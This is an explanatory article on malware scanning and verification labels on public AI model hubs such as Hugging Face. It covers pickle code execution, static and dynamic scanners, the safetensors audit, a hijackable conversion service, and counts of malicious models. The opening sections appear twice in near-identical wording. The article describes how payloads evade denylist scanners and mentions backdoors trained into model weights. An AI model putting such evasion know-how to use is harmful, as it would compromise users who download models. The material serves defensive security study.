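# Security scanning and verification badges on public AI model repositories

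## How loading a downloaded model can run code

A model repository, or hub, is a public website where anyone can upload or download trained machine-learning models. The largest is Hugging Face. Most people who want their own speech recogniser or chatbot download a model that somebody else trained and load it on their own machine. Parts of the download can run as a program, sometimes during loading, so repositories scan uploads for malware and show the result beside each file as a scan label. Some accounts also carry a publisher badge, which identifies the account's owner and is unrelated to what the files contain. How much a downloader can conclude from either mark depends on what a model file is.

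Hugging Face's *Models* page counted 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. Eight months earlier, on 28 February, a crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, had returned 2,669,509. That is a net gain of a little over two thousand a day, far too many for people to inspect by hand, so nearly all of the checking has to be automatic. Most of these models have hardly any users. According to Hugging Face's summer report, which the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads over their whole lifetime, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. (Confusingly, people also use "repository" for the page of a single model, as that report does.)

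The Hugging Face site belongs to a company of the same name, which is still independent. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion, as chief executive Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The US Justice Department has since begun asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and lists safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but he does not discuss how the site checks files.

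### What a model repository holds

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Training software saves them by serialization, which turns a model in memory into a file, and loading reverses the process. Some formats also store a computation graph, a description of the operations that turn an input into an output. A configuration file specifies the software framework, the architecture and settings such as vocabulary size. If the architecture is unusual, the publisher may add Python code that defines it. Language models usually come with a chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model takes as input.

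Python code is the obvious place for instructions, so Hugging Face's own loading library runs it only if the user opts in. The chat template is also a script, written in a small language for formatting text. Instructions are less obvious in a computation graph, where nearly all operations do arithmetic. But TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, also provides operations that access files, and a graph can include them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists leaked files and shell access among the results of abusing these operations. Configuration files hold only settings, but the loading software acts on them.

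The weights have been the main worry, even though they are numbers and ought to be the safe part. This is because PyTorch, the framework behind most of these models, has by default saved them with pickle.

### Pickle as a small machine

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, that the loader carries out in order. The loader keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The item on top at the end is the loaded object.

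Loading plain text from a pickle file doesn't run any function. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* shows a single sentence saved as five instructions, called opcodes. In order, they state the format version, give the length of what follows, put the sentence on the stack, keep a copy for reuse, and stop.

Richer objects need more. Python has no opcode for a complex number such as 3 + 4i, so the pickle file for one contains directions for making it. Leaving out the bookkeeping, loading goes like this:

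| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| two text opcodes | puts the names of a module and a function on the stack | "builtins", "complex" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | takes both names off and imports the function | the function `complex` |
| two number opcodes | puts the arguments on the stack | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
| TUPLE2 | bundles the arguments together | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
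| REDUCE | takes off the bundle and the function, calls the function, puts back the result | 3 + 4i |
| STOP | returns the top item | |

An older opcode, GLOBAL, does the same job as STACK_GLOBAL but reads the two names directly from the file.

The loader will import and call any function the file names, not just `complex`, with whatever arguments the file supplies. Python's standard library has functions that delete files and start other programs. A pickle file cannot define a new function, only refer to those already on the machine, but this restricts very little because Python has built-in functions that run text as code. An attacker can write an entire program as text and pass it as an argument. Hugging Face's page demonstrates this with a harmless program that prints a message. The load then continues and returns the sentence the recipient was expecting. A payload, the part of a malicious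 file that does the harm, can therefore run and still leave the user with a model that behaves normally.

Most explanations stop at the REDUCE opcode, but other opcodes can also run code or change objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-sensitive opcodes by whether they import, invoke or alter. Several invoking opcodes create an object from a class, which runs the class's set-up code. Another, BUILD, restores an object's saved state and can run one of the object's methods in the process. Altering opcodes add items to a list or entries to a dictionary. They normally fill in the object that the loader is rebuilding, but they can also change objects that existed in the running Python program before the load began and that will remain after it ends.

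Besides GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL, pickle can import functions through extension opcodes that contain only a number. The loader looks up the number in a registry to find the function, so the result depends on what the registry holds at that moment. Predicting what a pickle file will do therefore requires tracking the state of the machine step by step. A list of the names that appear in the file is a good start but can be incomplete.

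### Why harmless models need it too

Refusing any file that calls a function would block practically every pickled model. A typical PyTorch file contains a dictionary that matches each layer's name to an array of numbers, and a function must rebuild each array from raw bytes, a number type and a shape. Because the format relies on imports and function calls, their presence alone is no sign of an attack.

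Some publishers save the whole model as a Python object, including custom classes, rather than just the arrays. Loading the file then has to import and construct those classes. Qin and colleagues give the example of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Some YOLO files need customised functions, or general-purpose ones such as `getattr`, to rebuild components like the part that outputs the detections. `getattr` fetches a named part of any object. It is common in ordinary Python code, but it can also help an attacker reach a function that a scanner would recognise if the file named it directly.

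Qin and colleagues call pickle a code-based format because its files contain instructions for rebuilding objects. They contrast it with data-based formats, whose files can hold only the kinds of content a fixed schema allows. Their examples of data-based formats include safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of them, and GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally. A safetensors loader has no opcode for calling a function, so a file that follows the format cannot make the loader call one.

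I think the distinction is sound for loading, but it covers less than it appears to. TensorFlow's format stores its computation graph in Protocol Buffers, which Qin and colleagues also list as data-based. Reading the graph executes nothing, but running the model executes the operations the graph describes, including any that access files. Similarly, Ali and Case class GGUF as weight-only, but a GGUF file can also contain a chat template, which is a script.

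## How loading a downloaded model can run code

A model repository, or hub, is a public website where anyone can upload or download trained machine-learning models. The largest is Hugging Face. Most people who want their own speech recogniser or chatbot download a model that someone else trained and load it on their own machine. Parts of the download can run as a program, sometimes as soon as the model is loaded, so repositories scan uploads for malware and show the result beside each file as a scan label. Some accounts also carry a publisher badge, which identifies the account's owner but gives no information about what the files contain. How much a downloader can conclude from either mark depends on what a model file is.

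Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026, up from the 2,669,509 that *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found in a crawl on 28 February. That is a net gain of a little over two thousand a day, far too many for people to inspect by hand, so nearly all checking has to be automatic. Most of these models have hardly any users. Hugging Face's summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to a summary by the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

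The site belongs to a company of the same name, which is still independent for now. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion, as its chief executive Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has since begun asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. In the announcement, Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and lists safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but he does not explain how the site checks files.

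### What a downloaded model contains

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers learned in training. Training software saves them by serialization, which turns a model in memory into a file, and loading reverses the process. Some formats also store a computation graph, which describes the operations that turn an input into an output. A configuration file specifies the software framework, the architecture and settings such as vocabulary size. If the architecture is unusual, the publisher may add Python code that defines it. Language models usually come with a chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text given to the model.

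Python code is the obvious place for instructions, so Hugging Face's own loading library asks users to opt in before it runs any. The chat template is also a script, written in a small language meant for formatting text. Computation graphs are less obvious because nearly all their operations do arithmetic. However, TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, also provides operations that access files, and a graph can include them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists leaked files and shell access among the results of abusing these operations. Configuration files hold only settings, but they aren't inert either, because the loading software acts on those settings.

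In practice, the weights have been the main worry. They are numbers, so they ought to be the safe part of a model, but the widely used framework PyTorch saves them with pickle by default.

### Pickle as a small machine

Pickle is Python's built-in file format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, that the loader carries out in order. The loader keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The item on top at the end is the loaded object.

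When pickle saves plain text, the resulting instructions don't run any functions. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* shows this with a short phrase, which is saved as five instructions, called opcodes. In order, they give the format version, give the length of what follows, put the phrase on the stack, keep a copy for reuse and stop.

Richer objects need more. Python has no opcode for a complex number such as 3 + 4i, so the pickle file for one contains directions for making it. Leaving out the bookkeeping, loading goes like this:

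| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| two text opcodes | puts the names of a module and a function on the stack | "builtins", "complex" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | takes both names off and imports the function | the function `complex` |
| two number opcodes | puts the arguments on the stack | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
| TUPLE2 | bundles the arguments together | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
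| REDUCE | takes off the bundle and the function, calls the function, puts back the result | 3 + 4i |
| STOP | returns the top item | (empty) |

An older opcode, GLOBAL, does the same job as STACK_GLOBAL but reads the two names directly from the file.

The loader will import and call any function the file names, not only `complex`, with whatever arguments the file supplies, and Python's standard library has functions that delete files and start other programs. A pickle file cannot define a new function, only refer to those already on the machine, but this restricts very little. Python has built-in functions that run text as code, so an attacker can write an entire program as text and pass it as an argument. Hugging Face's page demonstrates this with a harmless program that prints a message. The load then continues and returns the text the recipient expected. A payload, the part of a malicious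 file that does the harm, can therefore run and still leave the user with a model that behaves normally.

Most explanations focus on the REDUCE opcode, but others can also run code or change existing objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-sensitive opcodes by whether they import, invoke or alter. Several invoking opcodes create an object from a class, which runs the class's set-up code. Another, BUILD, restores an object's saved state and can run one of the object's methods in the process. Altering opcodes add items to a list or entries to a dictionary. They normally fill in the object that the loader is rebuilding, but they can also change objects that existed in the running Python program before the load began.

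Besides GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL, pickle can import functions through extension opcodes, which contain only a number. The loader looks up the number in a registry to find the function, and the result depends on what the registry holds at that moment. Predicting what a pickle file will do therefore requires tracking the pickle machine's state step by step. A list of the names that appear in the file is a good start, but it can be incomplete.

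### Why harmless models need it too

Refusing every file that calls a function would block practically every pickled model. A typical PyTorch file contains a dictionary that matches the name of each layer's weights to an array of numbers, and a function must rebuild each array from raw bytes, a number type and a shape. Because the format relies on imports and function calls, their presence alone is not a sign of an attack.

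Some publishers save the whole model as a Python object, including its custom classes, so loading it has to import and construct those classes. Qin and colleagues give the example of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Some YOLO files need custom functions, or general-purpose ones such as `getattr`, to rebuild components like the part that outputs the detections. `getattr`, which fetches a named part of any object, is ordinary in Python code, but it can also help an attacker reach a function that a scanner would have recognised by name.

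Other formats lack this flexibility. Qin and colleagues call pickle a code-based format because its files contain instructions for rebuilding objects. They contrast it with data-based formats, whose files can hold only the kinds of content a fixed schema allows. Their examples include safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of them, and GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally. A safetensors file cannot specify a function call because the format has no instruction for one.

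The distinction holds for loading a model but does not cover what happens when the model runs. TensorFlow stores its computation graphs in Protocol Buffers, which Qin and colleagues also list as data-based. Reading such a graph executes nothing, but running the model executes the operations the graph describes, including any that access files. Similarly, Ali and Case class GGUF as weight-only, but a GGUF file can also contain a chat template, which is a script.

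### Static and dynamic scanners

A static scanner inspects a file without loading it. Python includes a tool that lists the opcodes in a pickle file without executing them. Hugging Face uses it to extract every import, then displays the list next to the file and highlights suspicious entries. This is fast and puts the scanning machine at little risk, but the scanner must first find the pickle. PyTorch wraps its pickle data in a ZIP archive, other tools use other containers, and a file whose name ends in ".bin" may be a bare pickle or one of two kinds of archive. If the framework can unpack a container that the scanner can't, the payload reaches the user without being scanned.

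A dynamic scanner loads or runs the model in isolation and monitors what it does. Ali and Case's ModelShield starts the model in a separate process with limits on memory and processor time, and generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model. It then records the system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network. Disguising the code matters much less here, because a network connection looks the same however indirectly the file reached the function that opened it.

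Harmless software also makes many system calls. A single load can generate thousands, most of them from the framework itself, and the scanner has to identify the ones the model caused. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier dynamic system from Casey and colleagues were harmless. A dynamic scanner also records only what happens during the scan, so it misses a payload that waits for a particular input the scanner never supplies.

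Static scanners mostly judge a file by checking the functions it imports against a denylist or an allowlist. A denylist blocks only the functions it names, so it misses any dangerous function that its maintainers didn't think of. An allowlist permits only the functions it names, which means it also rejects harmless models that use something unusual. Neither works well for `getattr`, which can be safe or dangerous depending on its arguments and how the file uses the result.

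A false positive is a harmless file that a scanner flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious file that it passes as harmless. Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms on a site where almost every file is harmless. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026, and it identified 41 as malicious. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files would have raised more than a thousand false alarms on the same models, about 25 for each one ModelShield identified as malicious. People who see that many false alarms learn to ignore the warnings.

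### The attacker's position

An attacker needs no prior access to the victim's computer. Anyone can open an account and upload a malicious file, and its payload runs when the victim loads it, with the privileges of the process that loaded the model. If a researcher loads it from an ordinary account on a laptop, the payload can read the documents and stored passwords that the researcher's own programs can read. On a company server, it can access whatever the model-serving software can, which can include customer data.

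Ali and Case also assume that the attacker knows the weaknesses of the repository's scanners and can test a file against static scanners before publishing it. This seems right, since PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its pickle check, is open source. An attacker can run it privately and revise the file until it passes. Published detection rates for a static scanner are therefore likely to overstate its effectiveness, because the people who made the detected files may not have tested them first. Testing in advance is harder when a repository keeps its scanner private, although the attacker can still get some feedback from the scan label on an uploaded file.

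An attacker can't make anyone load the file, and most models draw fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, so obscurity protects a fair number of people. But one of the 41 models that Ali and Case found contained a reverse shell, a payload that connects back to the attacker and lets them run commands on the victim's machine. It had been on Hugging Face for three days without detection and had 108 downloads, though the count doesn't show how many of those copies anyone loaded.

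## The first scans and a safer file format, 2021 to 2023

Security researchers knew about the danger of pickle long before model sharing took off. Marco Slaviero presented a guide to exploiting it at the Black Hat conference in 2011, and Python's manual tells programmers never to load a pickle from a source they don't trust. Users of a model repository can't follow that advice, because they go there to load files from strangers.

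Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) applied the old warning about pickle files to machine learning. The New York security firm altered a PyTorch model so that loading it would list the files in the current folder and send them to a remote server. Python lets a program restrict what a pickle may import, but none of the machine-learning libraries the firm inspected did so.

In January 2021 Trail of Bits took its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, a site that indexes models stored on GitHub. They replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings. They vetted models for quality and usefulness, but they did not check who the publishers were or carefully audit the code, and they held users responsible for deciding whom to trust. Trail of Bits thought this inadequate, partly because an attacker could tamper with a model file while leaving the published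 source code clean, so a user who read the source would find nothing wrong.

### Fickling

The firm released a tool, Fickling, alongside the warning. Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which steps through a file's opcodes and writes out the calls as a short Python program instead of making them. The program is equivalent to what the real loader would run. This is feasible because pickle has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so a single pass covers everything in the file. That pass does not show what an imported function would do when called, or what code a module would run when imported.

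For a pickled list, Fickling prints one line that creates the list. If someone has injected a command into such a file, Fickling also prints a line that calls `eval`, Python's function for running text as code, and its safety check flags that line as "almost certainly evidence of a malicious pickle file". The check never reports that a file is safe, and even the plain list gets a warning that the file may still be dangerous.

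Fickling suited an analyst examining one suspicious file. The following year, HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickles that people had uploaded to public repositories between January and November. Each carried code from attack tools that both penetration testers and criminals use. The security start-up could not confirm that anyone had used the files in a real attack, though the servers they contacted had also been linked to other malware. One file was named after a website icon, so it may not have been disguised as a model.

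### How Hugging Face checked a new commit

Hugging Face had its own scanner by 2022. It runs when someone makes a commit, which is a saved change to a model's folder. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that every file goes through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. ClamAV compares files with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. It would catch, for example, a known Windows virus uploaded next to the weights.

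Hugging Face acknowledged that ClamAV did not cover pickle exploits. A dangerous pickle may contain only the name of a standard Python function and a line of freshly written text, neither of which matches any known malware. (The gap has since narrowed. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, later added detection of risky pickles.)

Hugging Face also ran pickled files through an import scan, which lists a file's imports without loading it and compares them with the company's own lists of safe and unsafe names.

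The pickled list in the Fickling demonstration contains the number 1, the text "2" and a small dictionary that maps 3 to 4. Its opcodes create an empty list, put the number and the text on the stack, build the dictionary, add all three items to the list and stop. None of them imports anything, so there are no names to compare with the list of safe names and nothing to highlight. An ordinary weights file imports the functions that rebuild its arrays, so the list of safe names has to include them.

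The scanner flags a file on Hugging Face called "totally-harmless-model", from the account of Yannic Kilcher, who made a video in 2022 about the dangers of loading open-source models. The weights file imports `eval`, a built-in Python function, and that import alone is enough to trigger the warning. The check is fast because the scanner doesn't need to work out what the text passed to `eval` would do, but this also means a demonstration can receive the same mark as code written to steal.

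Hugging Face reasoned that importing `eval` always leaves a trace, so reading the opcodes should catch malicious use. This is reasonable for `eval` but much less reassuring for the thousands of other functions a pickle can name, and researchers later found ways past scanners of this kind. Hugging Face warned in its disclaimer that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it does not actively audit Python packages, and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. It left the final decision to the user. On the same page, it proposed a stricter scan based on an allowlist. Fickling later adopted this approach in the version that Trail of Bits introduced in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

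ClamAV's verdict appears as an "ok" or "infected" badge. If a file has neither, its scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have failed. Scanning can take a few minutes, so a missing badge on a new file doesn't indicate whether the file is safe. If any file is unsafe, the site warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove it. Once the owner removes the file, the repository appears as safe again.

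### Scanners to run at home

Picklescan, an open-source tool by Matthieu Maitre, let people do the import check on their own machines. The listing for its first release on PyPI, Python's public package index, was titled *Python Pickle Malware Scanner* and used Kilcher's file as the example. The tool could scan a local folder, a web address or a model on Hugging Face. It followed ClamAV's convention of returning 0 for a clean result, 1 for malware and 2 for a failed scan. Without a separate code for failure, an automated system could treat a scan that crashed on a strange file as one that found nothing.

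The two efforts soon began to refer to each other. The PyPI listing for picklescan's next release, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, cites Hugging Face's 2022 documentation. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about a check the site later added from the security firm JFrog, names picklescan among the tools for protecting Hugging Face users.

Both tools dealt with pickle, but other formats can also carry code. In October 2023 the AI security company Protect AI released ModelScan, which also covered H5, a format used by the Keras framework, and TensorFlow's SavedModel. Protect AI's *Announcing ModelScan* credits Maitre's work as a heavy inspiration. ModelScan likewise searches a file's contents for unsafe operations without loading the model. Protect AI recommended scanning a downloaded model before use, after any training, and before deployment,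 because a scan at download can't detect later tampering.

McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, later tested the tool on a PyTorch sentiment-analysis model. The original file passed. McRee then injected a command that read a file of Google Cloud credentials. The altered model ran the command and still returned its usual prediction, and ModelScan flagged it as critical. The trial shows that the tool works on a simple attack. McRee adapted the attack from ModelScan's own demonstration, and it directly called a function that runs system commands, which is among the easiest things for a scanner to detect.

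### A format with nothing to execute

No scanner could change the fact that pickle files are programs. In EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face and its partners wrote that for existing PyTorch files, "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files". Safetensors, Hugging Face's replacement for pickled weights, has no imports, so there is no need to guess which ones are dangerous.

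A safetensors file begins with a number that gives the length of the header, which follows as JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. The rest of the file is the weights, packed end to end. For each array of weights, the header lists its name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the packed data.

These entries have to agree with one another. The format's specification, in Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, gives the example of an array of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256. That makes 4,096 numbers at two bytes each:

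end − begin = 1 × 16 × 256 × 2 = 8,192 bytes

If this array begins at position 0, it must end at 8,192, and the next one must begin there. The loader rejects the file if an array has the wrong size, if there is a gap or an overlap between two arrays, or if any bytes are left over after the last array. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a separate limit of 100 MB on the header, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

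Loading therefore consists of reading labels, checking some arithmetic and treating stretches of bytes as arrays. The publisher chooses only names, shapes, numbers and optional text notes. To run code through such a file, an attacker would need a bug in the loading software. Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind such bugs. The format also loaded faster than others, by around 100 times on an ordinary processor according to EleutherAI, a research group that helped arrange the audit.

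### What the auditors found

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, a company known for image generators, asked Trail of Bits for an outside review of safetensors before making it the default. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity, from a five-day review by two consultants in March 2023. The reviewers judged the library's memory safety strong, but its arithmetic, handling of untrusted data and documentation weak.

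This audit led to the rule against leftover bytes. The library had checked that each array followed the previous one, but not that the file ended after the last one, so an attacker could append a second file. The result is a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might open it as a safetensors model and another as a Keras model with different contents, so a scanner's clean verdict on the first model does not apply to the second. The Trail of Bits report is itself a polyglot, both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four sample polyglots.

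Another medium-severity finding concerned the calculation of an array's size from its dimensions. If the dimensions were extremely large, their product could overflow, exceeding the largest number the computer could store and wrapping round to a small one. A false shape could then appear to match the data. The flaw could crash a program that used the array but did not allow code execution. The library now checks for this overflow.

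By the end of April 2023, Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face reversed its fix for the tenth, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch and other libraries legitimately produce them. The remedies for the other nine varied. For headers that use the same name twice, Hugging Face improved the documentation. The official library refuses such files, but other JSON readers may keep either the first entry or the last, so two programs could load different weights from one file. The specification now forbids duplicate names, with a note that some readers may not enforce the rule.

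Even with these qualifications, the audit is good evidence for the central claim. Specialists with access to the source code looked for a way to make the loading library run code and reported none. But the review was short and covered only one version, and EleutherAI acknowledged in its announcement that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. Safetensors has since spread widely. In 2026 Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model*, the project's maintainers called the move a step towards safe formats "everywhere by default", which implies that pickle is still in use.

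None of the checks cover what the model does. A publisher can train in a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and save the model as a valid safetensors file. The library doesn't even check the weights for obviously broken values, such as infinity. One safe file also doesn't make the rest of the folder safe. The folder may also hold Python code, a chat template and a pickled copy of the same weights, and the user's software determines which copy gets loaded. Hugging Face's own libraries load the safetensors copy by default when a complete set is available.

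### The converter as a target

The new format didn't help models already saved in the old one, so Hugging Face ran a public conversion service. According to Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors*, the service downloads the pickled weights, converts them and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or decline. Anyone could ask it to convert any public model, even one they didn't own.

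However, the service had to load a pickle before converting it. Hugging Face presented this as a benefit to users. According to its *Diffusers documentation*, anything harmful in the file would affect the site instead of the user's computer, and the company was equipped to deal with it.

The auditors had already reported, as one of their ten findings, that the conversion script loaded pickles without restriction, so a malicious model could run code on the machine doing the converting. Dahlgren and colleagues left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its servers or what protections surrounded it. For the long term, they suggested using PyTorch's restricted loading mode or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved. The prompt helps someone converting a file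 by hand but doesn't protect an automatic service, where nobody would read it.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer reported that the hosted service used the same script and the same unrestricted loading. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how a malicious model submitted for conversion could take control of the service's environment. That environment held the credentials of the official bot that opened the pull requests. An attacker could have stolen them and proposed altered weights to any repository on the site under Hugging Face's name. HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could have changed the service to tamper with every model it later converted.

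The evidence for these steps varies. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) describes a test on a local copy of the service, but HiddenLayer reports that its researchers also put a malicious model through the live converter, obtained a pull request and received a web request from the machine. They did not take the bot's credentials. They tested lasting changes only on an imitation they had built, so it is a plausible inference that such changes would also work on the real service.

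HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot and found that Microsoft and Google had accepted some of its changes. This measures how much people trusted the bot, not how many models had been altered. HiddenLayer reported no sign of tampering in the popular Google model it singled out. But an owner would have had trouble noticing tampering, because the new weights in a pull request are numbers that nobody can review by eye.

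HiddenLayer told Hugging Face before publishing. Security Boulevard's article contains no reply from Hugging Face, but the company responded by changing its software. Its published conversion code now follows the auditors' recommendation to load files in PyTorch's weights-only mode, which blocks imports outside a permitted set. Starting with version 2.0, its server software for language models no longer converts pickles automatically unless the operator opts to trust the publisher's code. The *text-generation-inference documentation* calls the old files "a huge security risk" and directs operators who don't trust a model's authors to the conversion service.

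Other conversion tools have had similar problems. In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative disclosed a flaw in a converter within Transformers, Hugging Face's model-loading library, in *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). The converter executed supplied text as Python code without properly checking it, so an attacker who persuaded someone to convert a malicious model could run code on that person's machine.

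## More scanners and the labels they produce, 2024 to 2025

The three malicious pickle files that HiddenLayer reported in 2022 showed that harmful uploads existed, but not how common they were. In 2024 three groups searched Hugging Face broadly, and their totals ranged from 91 to 3,354 models. The totals differ more because the groups counted different things than because some searched harder.

### Counting malicious models

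Protect AI published first, with *Taking Security at Face Value* in January 2024. The company ran ModelScan on more than 400,000 models and found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, either when the model loads or when it makes a prediction. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. It missed most of these because its scanner read only pickle files, but a few files called functions such as `exec` that the scanner should have caught. ModelScan also looked for Lambda layers, which let the publisher of a Keras model put their own Python code inside it.

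Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that the 3,354 models "had malicious code", but Protect AI's own post claimed only that they could run code, which a model can do without being malicious. Protect AI described one model that was plainly worse, with a Lambda layer that downloaded a program from the internet and ran it, but didn't estimate how many others were like that. The company released the figures on the day it launched Guardian, a commercial scanner.

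JFrog's search followed in February. The firm checked every new model several times a day, concentrating on PyTorch and Keras, according to its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. After excluding false positives, it reported about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". PyTorch models made up 95% of them, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

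JFrog looked most closely at goober2, a model from a new account named baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. The model soon disappeared, but the same payload turned up with different addresses in models from another account, star23. One of these had a warning on its page not to download it. JFrog took the research network and the warning as signs that the uploaders might be researchers, though it objected that researchers shouldn't publish a working exploit that connects to a real server. JFrog also let the payload connect from a decoy machine stocked with fake credentials, but no commands arrived during the day the connection lasted.

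JFrog's post seems inconsistent about how many models were harmful. It says that all of the roughly 100 models carried harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to get some code to run, for example by opening the calculator. JFrog later told a reporter by email that 10 were "truly malicious", according to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Ten is therefore the better figure for uploads that would have compromised someone's machine, though researchers may have written some of those too.

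*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest thing to an independent count. The team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, built a tool called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on Ant's internal copy of Hugging Face.

MalHug first extracts the pickle from a model file and looks for opcodes that import or call functions. If it finds any, it uses Fickling to turn the pickle into readable code. For Keras models, it decompiles the Lambda layers. It then applies taint analysis, which follows data through the recovered code. The researchers designated some calls as sources, such as reading the user's login name, and others as sinks, such as sending a web request. MalHug raises an alarm if data can flow from a source to a matching sink. Many harmless programs read a login name or send web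 requests, but a model file that sends the login name to a stranger's server is much harder to explain. Pattern rules cover what this analysis can't follow, such as shell commands written as text. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

MalHug identified 91 of 705,991 models as malicious, of which 76 were pickles and 15 were Keras models with Lambda layers. Excluding the 133,058 empty repositories, that is about one in 6,300. The count includes some proofs of concept as well as models with reverse shells. Ten of star23's models had reverse shells that connected to servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The team separately found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts, one of which stole passwords saved in Chrome.

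MalHug may well have missed some malicious models. Its first filter used Fickling and ModelScan, so it would miss whatever they missed, and Zhao and colleagues had no good collection of known malicious models for measuring its miss rate. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that JFrog's own total later rose to 400 among more than a million models. Even so, the searches meant to judge what the code did found hundreds of malicious models at most, while the search that counted models able to run code found thousands. The scanners that Hugging Face later added also divide between these two approaches.

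### Three outside scanners

Hugging Face added Protect AI's Guardian scanner in October 2024. According to *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, by mcpotato and sean-pai, Guardian scans the files in every public model repository as soon as the owner uploads them. More than a million repositories were already online, so Guardian could not scan all the older models at once. Hugging Face redesigned its results display at the same time to show results from several scanners.

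Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and raised 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. These issues are not necessarily attacks, because Guardian treats any arbitrary code execution as a risk regardless of intent, on the grounds that attackers can disguise a payload as something innocent. It reads formats including pickle, Keras, TensorFlow and ONNX (used for moving models between frameworks), and unpacks nested archives. Protect AI says that the pickle scanner examines "execution paths", which suggests it checks more than names, but doesn't explain whether the scanner follows data from one call to the next.

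JFrog joined on 4 March 2025 with the opposite policy. JFrog (2025) argues that finding code in a model is only a start, because the code may be harmless. Its scanner extracts the code, decompiles it, rewrites it in a standard form and checks whether this use of it is dangerous. A press release, reprinted in KBI.Media's *JFrog and Hugging Face Team to Improve Machine Learning Security and Transparency*, calls this "deep data flow analysis". Hugging Face says, more modestly, that the scanner parses any code it finds and checks for malicious use.

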